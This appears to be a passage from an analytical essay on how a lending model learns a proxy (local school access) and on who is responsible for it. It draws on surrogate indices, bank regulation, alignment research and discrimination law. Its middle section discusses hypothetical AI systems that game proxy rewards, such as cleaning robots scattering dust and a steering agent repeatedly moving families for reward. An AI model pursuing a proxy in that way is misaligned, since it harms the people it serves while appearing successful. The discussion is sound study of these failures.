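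Most of the other outcomes are hard to predict. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, attributes this partly to the long gap between inputs and outcomes, during which many random shocks go unrecorded. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the same study and concluded that people should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

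A proxy can affect decisions even when the model predicts poorly. A lender that must choose half its applicants will rank them by score even if the scores explain only 5% of the variation in outcomes, and whatever input accounts for that 5% will determine who gets a loan. With few past cases, the model's weights would also be unreliable, so the ranking could depend partly on chance patterns in the sample.

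The direct test of the lender's table would be to train the same kind of model on the same people, first with a short label and then with a long one, and compare the weights. Neither of the Fragile Families studies did this. Salganik and colleagues withheld the families' locations for privacy, and Cantrell and colleagues used one fixed horizon and suggested varying it in future research. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer. It compared rules for choosing whom to treat, some derived from one to six months of revenue and one from 18 months. The rules based directly on early revenue did not detectably outperform existing practice. However, the comparison measured how much money each rule made, not which inputs each one relied on.

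### What reviewers can and can't see

The second effect of a long horizon is label delay. During the blind period before outcomes arrive, reviewers can still look at the model itself. In a formula with two inputs, a weight of 0.45 on N is visible on the first day. But reviewers can't find out for ten years whether new applicants from areas with poor schools actually end up worse off. The delay therefore hides errors more than it hides the dependence on N. With thousands of inputs, the weights are much harder to interpret, so reviewers would have to rely more on outcomes, which they don't have yet.

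Delay also ties the model to old conditions. Suppose that in the year the lender starts using its model, the city makes its schools more equal, and N's yearly push drops from 0.1 to 0.02. The right ten-year weight for new applicants then falls from 0.45 to 0.09. A lender with a one-year label could retrain after a year and pick up the full change. The lender with a ten-year label could also retrain every year on the latest applicants to complete their ten years, but at first most of those years would have come before the change. N's weight would be 0.37 after one year, 0.18 after five and 0.09 after ten. Until then, the lender would be penalising people for a disadvantage that had mostly gone. Wisconsin's dropout model, which scores pupils years before they are due to graduate, has a similar delay.

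Reviewers can check the model against early results, but these can also mislead. In the long-run population, the ten-year model's scores correlate at 0.62 with applicants' finances one year later, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on a one-year label. A reviewer might conclude that the ten-year model is faulty, even though it is the best possible linear model for its own label. Another reviewer might accept a poor result as normal for a long-range model and so miss a real fault. Nobody can tell from early results which reviewer is right without knowing how early and late outcomes are related.

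### Using early indicators in place of final outcomes

Economists have a method for this problem. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, adapt an idea from medicine, where researchers may use tumour size as an early stand-in for death. The method has three steps:

1. In older records that contain both early and final outcomes, fit a model that predicts the final outcome from several early ones.
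2. Run an experiment on new people and record only the early outcomes.
3. Put those into the model, and compare the average predicted final outcome of the treated and untreated groups.

The prediction in step 3 is the surrogate index. The 2019 version of the paper applies it to a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

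*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. Unconfoundedness requires that no unrecorded factor affects both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy requires that once the early outcomes and the person's starting characteristics are known, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the final outcome. Comparability requires that the relationship between early and final outcomes is the same in the old records as among the new people.

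The lender's example violates the surrogacy assumption. Suppose N is a real cause of residents' finances, and a city opens good schools in randomly chosen districts, raising N there by one unit. Residents' finances are 0.18 higher after two years and 0.45 higher after ten. In the older records, each extra unit of finances at year two goes with about 0.38 extra units at year ten, so the index predicts a ten-year gain of only 0.07. It misses most of the effect because the schools continue to help after year two. An index built from earnings at ages 16 to 21 would probably have missed the gains in Moving to Opportunity for a similar reason.

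Adding N to the index as another early indicator solves this but creates a different problem. The index predicts a gain of 0.45, which is correct if N is a cause. If N is only a marker of family wealth, the index predicts a gain of about 0.30 when the true effect is zero.

The same choice matters if the lender trains its model on the index instead of waiting for the ten-year label. An index that contains only year-two finances gives the same balance between S and N as an ordinary two-year label. Adding N to the index gives exactly the ten-year weights, 0.11 and 0.45. The proxy then returns despite the shorter wait, and the lender might not notice.

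#### How early indicators perform in practice

Most of the practical evidence comes from online companies, which run thousands of short experiments but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), also based on Netflix data, concludes that the benefit of running more and faster tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability.

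When Facebook removed some quality controls from the feeds of a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox and describes how it can arise. A change might greatly increase use among loyal customers while slightly reducing it among customers who are close to leaving. Total use goes up, but more people cancel.

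Sigerson and colleagues also report that participants expected bias when companies learn the link between early and late outcomes from ordinary records instead of experiments. For example, people with more free time use a service more now and later, so present use predicts future use without causing it. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. A lender usually has only ordinary records and needs to predict over years rather than weeks, so the Netflix results are weak support for using early indicators in lending.

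### What US bank regulators ask for

US bank regulators addressed this problem in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They told banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". They also described back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes at intervals that match the model's forecast horizon.

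The full text, which the FDIC (2024), another bank regulator, also adopted, says that banks should eventually back-test models with long horizons. In the meantime, they should use "early warning" measures that start soon after the model goes into use, though these are "not substitutes for back-testing". It also asks reviewers to examine the choice of variables before a model goes into use and to test how its output responds to changes in its inputs. A reviewer who followed it could have questioned the lender's N in the first year, without any outcome data.

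On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance. Under the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the timing and frequency of validation depend on factors such as the model's purpose, how often it changes and the limits of the data. The new version drops the yearly minimum and the passage on long forecast horizons. It still describes comparing outputs with real outcomes as part of validation, but leaves the approach to each bank. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices resulting from poor model risk management.

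According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. Most consumer credit scores use labels that arrive within one or two years, so a bank that reviews them less often will still have outcomes to check. A bank whose label takes ten years to arrive would have none, and the new guidance no longer calls for early-warning checks during the wait.

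## Is a learned weight an objective?

Training on a ten-year label can give N, the measure of local school access, the largest weight in the lender's formula. But the model pursues N only if its decisions serve to bring N about and it would find another way to do so if circumstances changed. A formula can give N a large weight without meeting either condition.

### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

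*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone don't show that a system is an optimiser, because the definition depends on its internal workings. The paper uses a bottle cap to separate what a system is for from what it pursues, if anything. Somebody designed the cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't trying to do so.

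They distinguish three objectives:

- The base objective is the criterion that training uses to choose between possible models, which earlier sections called the training objective. For the lender it is squared error on applicants' finances after ten years.
- The mesa-objective is the criterion that a trained model uses in its own internal search, if it has one. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)
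- The behavioural objective is whatever the system's behaviour appears to optimise. Formally, it is what a perfect method for inferring goals from actions would recover.

The lender's model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search for anything. It does have a behavioural objective, but only in the sense that a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The model's would be something like "give each applicant the score 0.11·S + 0.45·N", which only repeats the formula.

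Hubinger and colleagues call a trained optimiser proxy-aligned when it pursues a proxy for the base objective and does well in training because the two are correlated there. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that tries to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot tries to maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. Both robots choose actions in order to increase the proxy. The lender's model is a weighted sum, which doesn't choose actions in order to increase anything, so by this standard it isn't proxy-aligned, however large the weight on N.

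### What counts as goal misgeneralization?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that doesn't require looking inside the system. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn reward, and the reward used in training is the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different objective, which they call the behavioural objective.

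To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the system's path through the environment, τ. The agent explanation supposes that the system is optimising some reward function, and averages over the possible ones. The device explanation supposes that it is following some fixed rule, and averages over possible rules. The definition requires low reward in the new environment and, on average,

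p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The behaviour must be more probable if the system has a goal than if it doesn't. Whether it is depends on which goals and rules seemed plausible beforehand. A formula with two weights is a very simple rule, so the lender's model would presumably be classed as a device without a goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or "desire" anything.

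One of Shah and colleagues' examples resembles the lender. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by fitting three weights, for cost, number of stops and night flying. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. Her past choices fit the weights 1, −5 and 2 equally well, and an assistant that learns those will later book her expensive night flights. It is still capable of booking the flights she would prefer, because changing its weights would be enough. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization. They also suggest that an image classifier meant to detect pneumonia could have a misgeneralized goal of detecting which hospital took the X-ray.

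The lender's model could qualify on the same terms. In the earlier case where N only marks family wealth and a city opens good schools in a poor district, the model scores people there too highly. A smaller weight on N would correct this, and the model behaves as if its goal were to favour people who live near good schools. Before the schools opened, there was no misgeneralization, because N had the best possible weight for predicting the label. The label is also a weak measure of ability to repay. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classes this kind of fault as goal misspecification, which is separate from misgeneralization but can occur in the same system.

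Later writers have changed the definition in different ways. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses it under the heading of internally represented goals, and requires behaviour in new conditions to competently advance a "high-level goal" other than the intended one. *Superintelligent Agents* uses a looser definition, in which an AI learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong in use.

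Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the true goal and the proxy goal more exactly, as reward functions. A training situation fails to distinguish them if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If the share of training situations that can distinguish them is no larger than the shortfall from perfect performance that training tolerates, a policy that always pursues the proxy can still pass as nearly optimal. This shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is.

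Abdel Sadek and colleagues also treat shortcuts in prediction, such as recognising the hospital, as similar to goal misgeneralization but distinct from it. Langosco and colleagues say that goal failures and capability failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, which the lender uses. So whether a scoring formula can misgeneralize a *goal* depends on the definition, and Shah and colleagues' is the broadest.

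### A predictor, a selector and a steering agent

It's more informative to ask what a system can do about N. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to do this. They draw a decision problem as a graph of causes and effects, with the decision and the reward among the nodes, and define two kinds of incentive:

- A response incentive on a variable exists if every optimal way of making the decision responds to changes in that variable.
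- An instrumental control incentive exists if the decision can affect the reward by changing that variable. The graph must contain a path from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, while gender has no effect. The graph allows a response incentive on race, even though race isn't an input, and rules one out for gender. It rules out a control incentive on either, because predicting a grade doesn't change anyone's race or gender. The graph shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are.

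Now consider three systems that the lender might build.

**The predictor** only writes a score in each applicant's file. It has a response incentive on N, since ignoring N would make its predictions less accurate. It has no control incentive, because a score in a file doesn't move anyone or improve a school. It has learned a proxy, but it has a proxy objective only in the sense that a bottle cap has an objective.

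**The selector** approves everyone who scores above 0.2. With the ten-year weights, it would approve about a third of the long-run population from the previous section, and their average N would be about 1, one standard deviation above the population average. The selector has only picked people whose N was already high, though somebody who saw only the list of borrowers might think it was trying to raise N.

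The selector's weights come from minimising error on past records, which new loans can't change. So although a home loan can change where somebody lives, training doesn't reward the selector for moving people, unless repeated retraining introduces such a reward, a possibility examined in experiments on myopic training. The selector has a proxy objective in Shah and colleagues' sense, like the flight-booking assistant, which also picks from a list it can't alter. The selector favours people with high N, but it doesn't try to increase N.

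The steering agent advises applicants on where to buy, and its reward is their financial position ten years later. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls such a reward consequentialist because it scores outcomes, unlike a reward for imitating human advisers. The agent can learn to steer people towards schools without anyone mentioning schools to it.

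Suppose it can steer an applicant from an area where N is −1 to one where N is 1. The home there costs more, which lowers the applicant's present finances by half a standard deviation. Using the same yearly rule as before, the effects on the applicant's finances are:

| | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| True effect if schools improve finances | −0.20 | +0.84 |
| True effect if N only marks family wealth | −0.40 | −0.05 |
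| Effect predicted by a model fitted to old records, if N only marks family wealth | −0.24 | +0.66 |

If schools improve people's finances, the graph has a path from steering, through N, to reward, and the agent has a control incentive on N. Which way it steers people depends on the reward's horizon. It would learn to keep them out of the expensive area if the reward came after one year, but to send them there if it came after ten.

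If N is only a marker, the path doesn't exist, and an agent that learned from the results of its own advice would eventually learn that steering people towards good schools doesn't help them. We can't tell from the predictor's weight on N whether a control incentive would exist, because the weight can be the same either way. The adults in Moving to Opportunity didn't earn more after moving, so the marker rows may be closer to the truth for home buyers.

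The last row is the most worrying. A lender that didn't want to wait ten years might use its existing model's score as the agent's reward. Steering somebody to a better school district always raises that score, whether or not it helps them, so the agent would keep recommending a move that leaves people slightly worse off. The lender has then added a path to the graph from steering, through N, to reward, which makes a weight in its existing model part of the agent's objective. This is technically a misspecified reward and not goal misgeneralization, but it is the most direct way a learned weight could become something a system pursues.

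Everitt and colleagues suggest a remedy for a similar problem, in which a system that recommends posts can get more clicks by changing users' opinions. They would reward the system for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. The lender could similarly calculate the score from the applicant's original neighbourhood, so that moving the applicant wouldn't raise it. But then the agent would also get no reward for moves that really do help.

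### Refugee assignment

Some real systems already choose locations for people to improve an outcome. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, trained models on past placements to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each possible location. A separate step then matched families to locations to maximise predicted employment, within each location's capacity. The outcome was employment 90 days after arrival for the United States and employment in the third year for Switzerland. Applying the method to past arrivals, they estimated gains in employment of roughly 40 to 70% over the actual assignments.

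This system acts on location much as the steering agent does, but people wrote down its objective, "maximise employment", and location is openly the means. Hubinger and colleagues discuss designs like this, in which programmers build the search by hand and training supplies only the predictions. They think such designs avoid some kinds of misalignment, though the learned predictions can still be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

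The short US horizon also matters, because a city with plenty of low-paid work available immediately would score higher than one where people spend a year in training and earn more later. If the label were earnings after ten years, people might be sent to quite different places, even though the matching step would be unchanged and officials would still describe location as a means to an end.

### Means and ends

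The steering agent could work in at least two ways. It might estimate each area's effect on an applicant's finances and choose the area with the best estimate, which would make N a means. Or it might choose the area with the best schools, which would make N an end. If, throughout training, the areas with the best schools were also the best for applicants' finances, both versions would give the same advice and earn the same reward.

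If the main employer near the good schools closed down, for example, an agent that treated N as a means would send people elsewhere once it learned of the closure, while an agent that treated N as an end would continue as before, perhaps very competently. Psychologists use the same idea to test animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes experiments in which a researcher moves the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, that is evidence of a goal and not just a habit. Abel and Ho suggest that the ability to combine a goal with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

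More data from the same conditions wouldn't necessarily separate the two versions, even when the data contain the answer. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and a system that is rewarded when the lamp lights. The timing shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But a system that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. Because training rewards only behaviour, it doesn't favour either system. The lender has the same problem when the action is a move to a good school district and the outcome comes ten years later.

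Long horizons may also make a model more likely to treat the means as an end. Working out the consequences of each choice ten years ahead takes a lot of computation, whereas checking the local schools takes very little. Hubinger and colleagues describe a proxy as a form of pre-computation, because training works out once that something is useful and the system doesn't have to repeat the work. They give the example of a child who avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to realise that the injury might slightly reduce its chances twenty years later. Langosco and colleagues also expect systems to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that provide more frequent reward. In one of their video-game experiments, agents that earned reward only for opening chests went on collecting keys they didn't need.

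This argument is plausible, but it holds only if the link between proxy and outcome is fairly stable, and only for systems that plan. It doesn't apply to the predictor, which does the same small calculation whatever the horizon.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show that treating a means as an end can do severe harm. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a rewarding goal state, and returns to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. Going round the loop then earns about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, mistakenly gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. The agent can earn 1 per step by staying there forever, but only about 0.21 by going round the loop,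 so it stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

This failure occurs because the agent can rarely reach the real goal but can stay at the intermediate step indefinitely. A ten-year outcome is also rare, and people can move house many times in ten years. If a steering agent were rewarded for every move to a better school district, as an early sign of success, it might get the most reward by moving the same families repeatedly. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, the reward is wrong, whereas Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with a trained system that substitutes the intermediate step for the real goal even when its reward is correct. In both cases, the system might look fine as long as pursuing the intermediate step also leads to the real goal.

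### Does the word "objective" add anything?

Describing the predictor as pursuing N doesn't seem to add anything. Anyone who knows its two weights can already calculate every score it will ever give, including in conditions nobody has seen before. The description could also mislead people into expecting the predictor to resist having N removed.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, even in much more complex systems, because any measurement shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A steering agent raises the same problem. Its goal might be school access, high house prices or wealthy neighbours, and if these always occur together, its past behaviour fits all three.

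They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but did no better than chance. They concede that their detection method may be at fault. The experiment is also weak evidence about the lender, because the lender's dependence on N is visible in the formula. But it illustrates how uninformative a list of weights can be, which is another reason to want a different description.

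The case for talking about objectives is strongest for the steering agent. It might have millions of weights, and the lender couldn't tell from reading them what it will do next year. But the lender can make definite predictions from the hypothesis that the agent pursues school access. If the lender forbids it to recommend certain districts, it will find other districts with good schools. If it gets better information about the housing market, it will get better at placing people near those schools. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly argues that when a system plans, a more accurate model of the world can make things worse if the goal is wrong. The lender's scoring model is different in this respect, since in the marker case, recording family wealth and retraining would remove N's weight entirely.

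Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful tools, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. Describing a system as having a goal can be useful for prediction without identifying the one true goal, but the description must predict something that the simpler one doesn't. For the lender's scoring formula, it doesn't.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a way to locate goal-directedness. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For the same reason, they say that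 a trained policy with fixed weights generally isn't an agent, although the training process is.

On this view, the lender's objective is found in the whole cycle of collecting records and retraining. That cycle aims to accurately predict finances after ten years, and N is only a means, because retraining will reduce N's weight once it stops being useful. But this correction is slow because each outcome takes ten years to observe. In the earlier example where the city made its schools more equal, N's weight was still twice what it should have been after five years of annual retraining. During that time, the lender would treat N much as if it were an end in itself.

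## In what sense did nobody choose it?

People run the cycle of collecting records and retraining. They decide what to predict, what to record and what to do with the scores, and each of those decisions can change the weight on N without anyone thinking about schools. The table covers the lender's choices one at a time. The horizon figures come from the yearly rule, in which schools do improve finances. The other figures come from the earlier example in which N only marks family wealth and gets a weight of 0.4.

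| What the lender chose | Another option | What would happen to N |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label: financial position | Missed payments | Its weight would depend on how far family wealth helps people keep up payments |
| Outcome horizon: ten years | One year | Its weight would fall from 0.45 to 0.10 |
| Inputs: S and N | Add family wealth | Its weight would fall from 0.4 to 0 |
| People in the records: one city | A region where wealth and school access have a correlation of 0.3 | Its weight would fall from 0.4 to 0.15 |
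| Error measure: squared error | Squared error plus a charge of 0.8 per unit of weight | Its weight would fall from 0.4 to 0 |
| Threshold: 0.2 | −0.2 | Same weight, but both of the earlier applicants would get loans |
| Deployment: use the scores | Leave decisions to loan officers | The model's weight would affect nobody |

Builders often add a penalty on weights to keep a model simple. Here the penalty would also cut the weight on S from 0.6 to 0.2. Whoever set the penalty would probably be thinking about how reliable the weights were. As a side effect, their choice would determine whether neighbourhood counts.

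A long outcome horizon spreads these choices over many years. The people in the lender's training data applied at least ten years before the model existed, so it can use only what was recorded then. Perhaps a manager put school access on the form to help value the house. The executive picked the label a decade later, and may leave before the first outcomes of the model's decisions arrive. Neither of them chose a weight for N.

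### Four ways for N to get its weight

The lender's managers might have **written N into the objective**. For example, they could train the model to minimise

average of (Y − ŷ)² − 2b × average of (N·ŷ)

The second term rewards the model for giving high scores to people who live near good schools, and b sets the size of the reward. The weight on N becomes 0.4 + b, so with b = 0.2 it is 0.6. If the lender later records family wealth and retrains, the 0.4 disappears but the 0.2 stays, because someone chose to add it. N is then at least partly an intended criterion. The extra term would be in the code, and a policy paper or minutes would probably explain it.

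Somebody may instead have **supplied N as an input** because they expected it to help, and left its weight to training. That person decided that N could affect the model's decisions, but not how much or in which direction. Records from before training might include a contract with a company that sells school data and a list of inputs with a reason for each, but they would not include the weight of 0.4.

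In the third case, the weight is **foreseen and tolerated**. An analyst sees it in a validation report, or guesses in advance that it will appear, and a manager decides to go ahead. The records might include a comparison with a less accurate model that leaves N out. The manager accepts the weight for the added accuracy, although nobody wants N to count for its own sake.

The weight might also be **unforeseen**. The lender could have bought N as part of a bulk dataset that nobody read through, or the model could infer the same information from phone contracts and grocery purchases. The lender would have the training data, the code and the finished weights, but no document in which anyone discussed schools.

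An outsider can't always tell a tolerated weight from an unforeseen one, because a manager who noticed N may not have written it down. An unforeseen weight may also have been foreseeable, since anyone who knows about omitted variables could have predicted that some input would stand in for family wealth, even if they couldn't have said which. An unforeseen weight becomes a tolerated one when somebody at the lender finds it and leaves it in place.

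### A health algorithm with the wrong label

Sometimes the choice that caused the trouble is easy to find. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped a large US hospital pick patients for a programme of extra care. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm, which didn't use race as an input, was trained to predict medical costs over the following year.

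"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to compare the health of people with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it was succeeding at the task it was trained for. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

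Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by training new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those scored above the 97th percentile when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. The new label reduced the measured bias by 84%.

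Somebody chose cost as the label, and the choice would be in the design documents, but nobody needs to have wanted Black patients to get less care. This is the target misalignment described earlier, and the remedy is a better label. The lender's label has a similar fault, because financial position after ten years is a poor measure of ability to repay. But even with a perfect measure, the model might still give weight to N, since people with wealthy parents may really find it easier to keep up payments, so correcting the label can't be relied on to remove a learned proxy.

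Obermeyer and several colleagues followed this up in 2021 with an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells organisations to write down both what each algorithm should ideally predict and what it actually predicts. That would create the record the lender lacks. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring federally funded health providers to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This search starts with the inputs, but the fault in the hospital's algorithm was in its label.

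### Is choosing the label choosing the proxy?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that the main danger comes from the people who build an algorithm and choose its outcome, candidate inputs and training sample. They see this as partly good news, because those choices can leave better evidence than a loan officer's private thoughts. On this view, every learned proxy, and the responsibility for it, can be traced to somebody's decision. The table of the lender's choices supports the claim that proxies can be traced to decisions.

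It's less clear that responsibility follows. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people can't fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does if they couldn't predict or control it. Applied to the lender, this would mean that an executive who chose financial position as the label didn't choose a weight for N, just as someone who commissions a survey doesn't choose its results.

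That seems right about the executive, but it leaves out the order of events. The lender picks the label before anyone knows the weights but puts the model into use afterwards, so whoever approves the launch can check the weights first. They could hardly call N's weight a surprise in a model with two inputs. They have a better excuse if there are thousands, though they also chose to use a model they couldn't read. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, whereas the lender's weights stay fixed between training runs.

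So someone can be responsible for a weight they didn't intend, as with any other careless decision. Lawyers disagree about whether this responsibility is enough for a finding of discrimination.

### Hellman on the proxy problem

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) asks when a neutral trait counts as a proxy for a protected one such as race or sex. She sorts the existing answers into three groups.

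Statistical accounts are based on why the input predicts the outcome. She reads Prince and Schwarcz as saying that an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because of its link with the protected trait. This definition works for their insurer, which charges more to members of a genetic-disease support group. It fails for a bank whose algorithm isn't given race but uses zip codes, and so turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes would predict repayment even among people of one race, because they also reflect wealth and income, so the definition doesn't count them as a proxy. Tschantz reads Prince and Schwarcz as allowing the link with the protected trait to be only part of the explanation, in which case the zip code could qualify.

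Under historical accounts of proxies, such as the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's, an input is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. The zip code meets this condition, but membership in the support group probably doesn't, because people would join the group even in a society that had always treated them fairly.

On intentional accounts, an input is a proxy only if somebody picked it in order to select people with the protected trait. The US Supreme Court required this kind of intent in *Feeney* (1979), a case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference was sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted it "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. Hellman points out that on this account machine learning would involve almost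 no proxies.

She thinks each family describes one way people use the word, and sees no way to choose among them as descriptions. People want to know when the law, or morality, should treat the neutral trait as if it were the protected one. Calling something a proxy in this sense means that whoever uses it has to meet the heavier burden of justification that applies to race or sex, not that using it is wrong.

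What should count as a proxy depends on what the concept is for. Hellman imagines a club whose members can name someone to vote in their place. If the rules let the club president pick the substitute instead, that person is a proxy under the rules but arguably shouldn't be, because a vote is supposed to express the member's own choice. Similarly, deciding what should count as a proxy in discrimination requires a view of what discrimination is and why some traits are protected.

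Hellman approaches the first of these with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Lily Hu. Suppose Jack consciously rejects race as a factor in hiring but unknowingly sees an applicant as less qualified because the applicant is Black. On the *reasons* view, Jack doesn't discriminate by race, because race wasn't a reason he acted on. On the *causes* view he does, because the applicant's race caused the worse treatment. A model has no reasons of its own, so on the reasons view a learned weight is almost never a proxy for race unless a person told the system to find one. Hellman leaves open whether some computations might be similar enough to acting for a reason. On the causes view, a weight can be a proxy for race if race affects where people live and where they live affects their scores.

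Hellman takes the causes view. She thinks some traits are protected because treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than doing so by, say, the first letter of their surname. She therefore argues that an input should count as a proxy if race or sex is among its causes and using it expresses much the same thing as using race or sex directly. Under this test, marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex. A college's preference for applicants whose parents didn't graduate would not count, even if the college adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. The zip code is a closer case, but it plausibly counts because the history of lenders refusing Black neighbourhoods is so well known. She doesn't defend the causes view or her account of protected traits in the paper, and someone who rejects them could accept the rest of the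 argument and reach different verdicts.

N is much like the zip code, so on Hellman's view it could be a proxy for race in all four of the lender's cases, even if nobody chose it. But her view is harder to apply when the weight is hidden. If N is one of thousands of inputs and nobody has noticed it, it isn't obvious what its use expresses, or to whom. And if N marked only family wealth and had no link with race, the argument wouldn't apply, because wealth isn't a protected trait.

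### What Regulation B now requires

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. Regulation B, which implements it, recognised an "effects test" from 1977. As NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains, a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others could break the law even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't reasonably meet as well.

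The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The official commentary now covers neutral criteria only when they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected traits, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. This is close to the reasons view. Suppose that N lowers the scores of Black applicants and that the lender could have met its needs in a less harmful way:

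| How N got its weight | Under the old effects test | Under the new commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Written into the objective | Possible violation | Violation only if the aim was to help or harm a protected group |
| Supplied as an input | Possible violation | Violation only if somebody supplied it with that aim |
| Foreseen and tolerated | Possible violation | Probably none if the lender kept it for accuracy |
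| Unforeseen | Possible violation | None |

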